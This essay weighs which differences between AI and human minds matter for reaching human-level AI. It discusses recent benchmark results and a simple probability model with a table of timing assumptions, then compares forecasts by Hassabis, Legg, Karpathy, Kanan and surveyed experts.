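In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths* (2016), Griffiths points out that planes and birds both have to deal with aerodynamics, which people tend to miss when they say planes don't work like birds. He thinks the equivalent of aerodynamics for intelligence probably lies in the abstract problems a mind has to solve and their ideal solutions, which is Marr's computational level.

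We can judge whether a property is necessary by asking whether the job requires it or whether it is just one way of doing the job. Anything heavier than air needs lift, thrust and steering to fly. Flapping is one way to get thrust, and a propeller works just as well. Similarly, someone running a building project has to know in June what the client decided in March. A brain retains this information by changing its synapses, but the job requires only that the information be available when it is needed.

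Whether AI needs data efficiency depends on the work, so an objector who says it does has to specify which work. AI can learn English grammar without it, since developers can use trillions of words instead. Treating a new disease with ten known patients probably does require it, because nobody can collect ten thousand more cases.

Griffiths's 2016 list of hard problems includes "learning language from linguistic input alone" and "learning from very small amounts of data". Developers have since made enormous progress on learning language from text, but they did it by using large amounts of data.

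### Ability without likeness

Performance can rise a long way while most of the differences remain, as it has in mathematics. For Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, mathematicians wrote problems based on weeks of their own research. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The QbitAI journalist henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later and solved the only problem that no model had solved before.

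In 2021, a friend of Kokotajlo's objected that brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights. The friend also said that networks leave out much of the chemistry in and around neurons, and that they don't grow new neurons. Language models still differ from brains in these ways, so a machine doesn't need these features of the brain to do mathematics at this level.

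Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. This makes the result look more human-like, but it is weak evidence that Astra found the solution as he did, because the mathematics of a problem can lead solvers who work differently to similar proofs.

The cost of running AI models is a modern counterpart to the plane's fuel consumption. ARC Prize spent nearly $19,000 on the run in which Astra got its best score on the games of ARC-AGI-3. It paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, and it estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Machines remain vastly less efficient than people in this respect, but Astra still played better than the median person.

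Low scores also need careful interpretation. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a $300 budget per problem. Astra solved two and the other models solved none. But no person had solved these problems either, so the result is weak evidence of how machines compare with people.

In another test of research mathematics, AI systems were better at solving problems than at explaining their solutions and citing earlier work. First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade AI systems' answers to ten problems whose solutions its organisers already knew. The best system, built around Astra, solved nine, but the experts gave a third of its answers negative marks for exposition. When Astra worked by itself, only four of its ten answers cited earlier work adequately. A computer can check a proof for correctness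 but not for clarity, which a reader has to judge.

Choosing what to research is harder still to check, and people are better at it than models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

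The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. The human figure combines different people's scores, because often no single researcher outside the original pair had rated both proposals. A reader commented on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more effort.

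The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would succeed, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. That seems unlikely to explain scores so close to chance, but it could matter more as models improve.

Research judgement meets Kokotajlo's two tests better than glial cells or new neurons do. A machine can't run a research programme well without it, and it is difficult to train by reward when the results of a choice may take years to appear. It is much less clear how long this difference will last. Epoch's estimate of "decades" held for little more than a year, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up.

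### Six differences, ten years each

Even if people agreed on which differences matter, they could easily misjudge how long it would take to remove them all. Suppose six differences remain, engineers work on all of them at once, and progress on one does not affect the others. Each takes ten years on average to remove, and its chance of being removed is about 9.5% in every year that it remains, so the removal times follow an exponential distribution.

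The chance that a particular difference is gone after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is 63% after ten years. The chance that all six are gone is (1 − e^(−*t*/10))^6, which is about 6% after ten years, although engineers will have removed almost four of the six on average by then. The chance of removing all six reaches 50% after 22 years and 74% after 30.

The hardest difference to remove affects the timing much more than the number of differences does. If one of the six takes 50 years on average instead of ten, the median, the point at which the chance reaches 50%, moves to about 40 years. Doubling the list to twelve ten-year differences moves it only to 29.

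The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the effects of different assumptions.

| Assumption | All gone after 10 years | All gone after 30 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six differences, ten years each | 6% | 74% | 22 years |
| One of the six takes 50 years | 2% | 35% | 40 years |
| Twelve differences, ten years each | 0.4% | 54% | 29 years |
| Six differences with three causes | 25% | 86% | 16 years |
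| All six average 5 years or all average 20, with equal odds | 21% | 60% | 21 years |
| Engineers discover each difference only after removing the one before | Under 0.1% | 8% | 57 years |
| One takes 50 years, but engineers can compensate for it at once | 10% | 77% | 20 years |
| All research doubles in speed after five years | 22% | 98% | 14 years |
| One takes 50 years, and AI halves the time for the other five only | 9% | 45% | 35 years |

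The wait is shorter if some of the differences share a cause. One advance in vision, for example, might remove differences in both reading pictures and handling objects. If the six differences had only three causes, the median wait would fall from 22 years to 16.

People may also be wrong about all the differences in the same direction, for instance because they misjudge how much progress current methods can bring. In the row with equal odds of 5 and 20 years, the median hardly moves, but the chance of finishing within ten years more than triples, and the chance of not finishing within 30 years rises from 26% to 40%. Someone who doesn't know how hard the problems are should therefore take both early and late dates more seriously.

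The wait would be longest if engineers could not see some of the differences in advance. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success teaches researchers more about what human-level AI involves, so the goal moves further away as they approach it. In the extreme case, engineers would have to remove one difference before they could see the next, and the median wait would be 57 years. The actual wait is probably between this and the shorter estimates, because engineers already know about several differences and can work on them in parallel.

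Compensating for a difference helps most when that difference is the hardest one to remove. If continual learning was the 50-year problem, and good notes and frequent retraining made up for its absence, the median would fall from 40 years to 20. Compensating for one of the ten-year differences would reduce it by only about a year. These reductions apply only to human-level performance, and the median for human-like cognition would still be 40 years.

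AI-assisted research could speed up work on all the remaining differences, and it has begun to succeed on well-defined problems. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in a model. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. However, the agents had a score to improve, and TASTE suggests that models are much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. If AI speeds up work on the five easier differences but not on the 50-year one, the median falls only from 40 years to 35.

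The model is also biased towards optimism, because every difference in it eventually disappears. This assumes that engineers can remove them all and will want to. On the other hand, each difference in the model stays fully present until it disappears, while real differences usually narrow first, and a machine may be able to do most of a job long before it can do all of it.

### What forecasters have predicted

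Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to compare because they often use different definitions of it. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It doesn't call Astra AGI, although Astra got nearly full marks on its test.

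In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years, rather than asking them for dates. For the areas he knew best, he guessed 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* records similar answers from others, such as Melanie Mitchell's 5% for analogical reasoning.

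The method gives very different estimates depending on who answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that Hanson's answers imply a wait of 372 years, while a larger survey from 2016 implies 36. Answers from people in that survey who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield implied 142 years. Two thirds of the respondents said that progress was speeding up, which the calculation does not account for.

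That omission has turned out to be serious. By Mitchell's figure, analogical reasoning would have needed another 380 years from 2012, but by 2026 the best models beat most people on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test at least one kind of analogical reasoning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that nobody has a good sense of how much research remains, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that human-level AI is only five years away. It is an equally good reason to doubt an estimate of centuries, since the percentage of progress made so far means little if nobody knows how much research is needed in total.

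In October 2025, Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to work through the differences that kept AI agents from replacing an employee or an intern. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes his list: the agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, couldn't operate a computer properly and had no continual learning.

That forecast is fairly optimistic about the individual problems, although many people took it as sceptical. If the four problems are independent, an even chance of solving them all within ten years requires each to take only about five and a half years on average. Progress on using ordinary software has been faster than that. Eleven months after the forecast, OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability. Continual learning has progressed much less, and it may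 well determine whether Karpathy's decade was too long or too short.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) collects statements from attendees of a workshop on neuroscience and AI. One of them, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan, wants to retire the term AGI because it now covers both economic automation and human-like cognition. He expects language models to automate a great deal, but he predicts that the first genuinely human-like systems will appear by the mid-2030s and "will not be LLMs". He thinks these systems will have to learn continually, imagine outcomes internally instead of "talking to think", and have some kind of body.

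The flight analogy doesn't help Kanan's case, because a plane can fly without flapping but would have to flap to be more like a bird. If the aim is a machine that thinks as people do, every property on his list is necessary almost by definition, and engineers can't make up for a missing one. His date is therefore bolder than Karpathy's, though the two are close. He also gives no detailed reason why ten years should be enough, and developers who can sell automation have less incentive to build human-like machines. Copying a brain would probably not be faster, since the workshop itself expects a hardware version of the human brain to be more than 20 years away.

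In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when a computer system would have subjective experience and a capacity for welfare roughly as high as a typical person's. The median probability estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Most of the experts thought that AGI would come first.

Unlike the curve for six differences, these estimates level off well below 100%. Some experts doubted that such a system was possible, and many allowed for a catastrophe that would prevent anyone from building it. The median estimate for 2040 also varied by expertise, from about 50% among specialists in digital minds and in AI to 35% among philosophers and other academics and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably more likely to take part.

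The earliest dates come from two founders of Google DeepMind. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost nobody could pass this test, so a machine might match ordinary people at every mental task years before passing it.

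According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), Legg put the chance at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The name "Minimal AGI" suggests a lower standard, but the deadline was only about 13 months away. If six independent differences remained, each would need about a 93% chance of disappearing in that time for the overall chance to be 65%. The forecast makes more sense if Legg thinks that only one or two obstacles remain, that they share a cause, or that engineers can work around them.

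| Forecast | What should arrive | When | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Probably before 2028 | Ordinary mental tasks that defeat the best systems become hard to find |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | A system with only the knowledge of 1911 derives general relativity |
| Karpathy | An agent that can replace an employee or intern | About 2035 | Agents learn a job and keep what they have learned |
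| Kanan | Human-like AI that is not a language model | Mid-2030s | A new kind of system learns throughout its life and plans without words |
| Caviola and Saad's experts | A computer with subjective experience | Even odds by 2050 | There is no agreed test |

These dates conflict less than they seem to. Someone could consistently expect Minimal AGI in 2027, human-like cognition in 2035, and conscious machines in 2050 or never. The clearest disagreement is between the DeepMind founders and Karpathy, because all three focus mainly on what a system can do.

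Much of the timing depends on how well engineers can compensate for the lack of continual learning. An employer could test this by giving an agent a job for a year, with whatever notes and model updates its developer provides. If the agent still makes the same mistakes in December that its manager corrected in February, Karpathy's date will look more plausible than Legg's.
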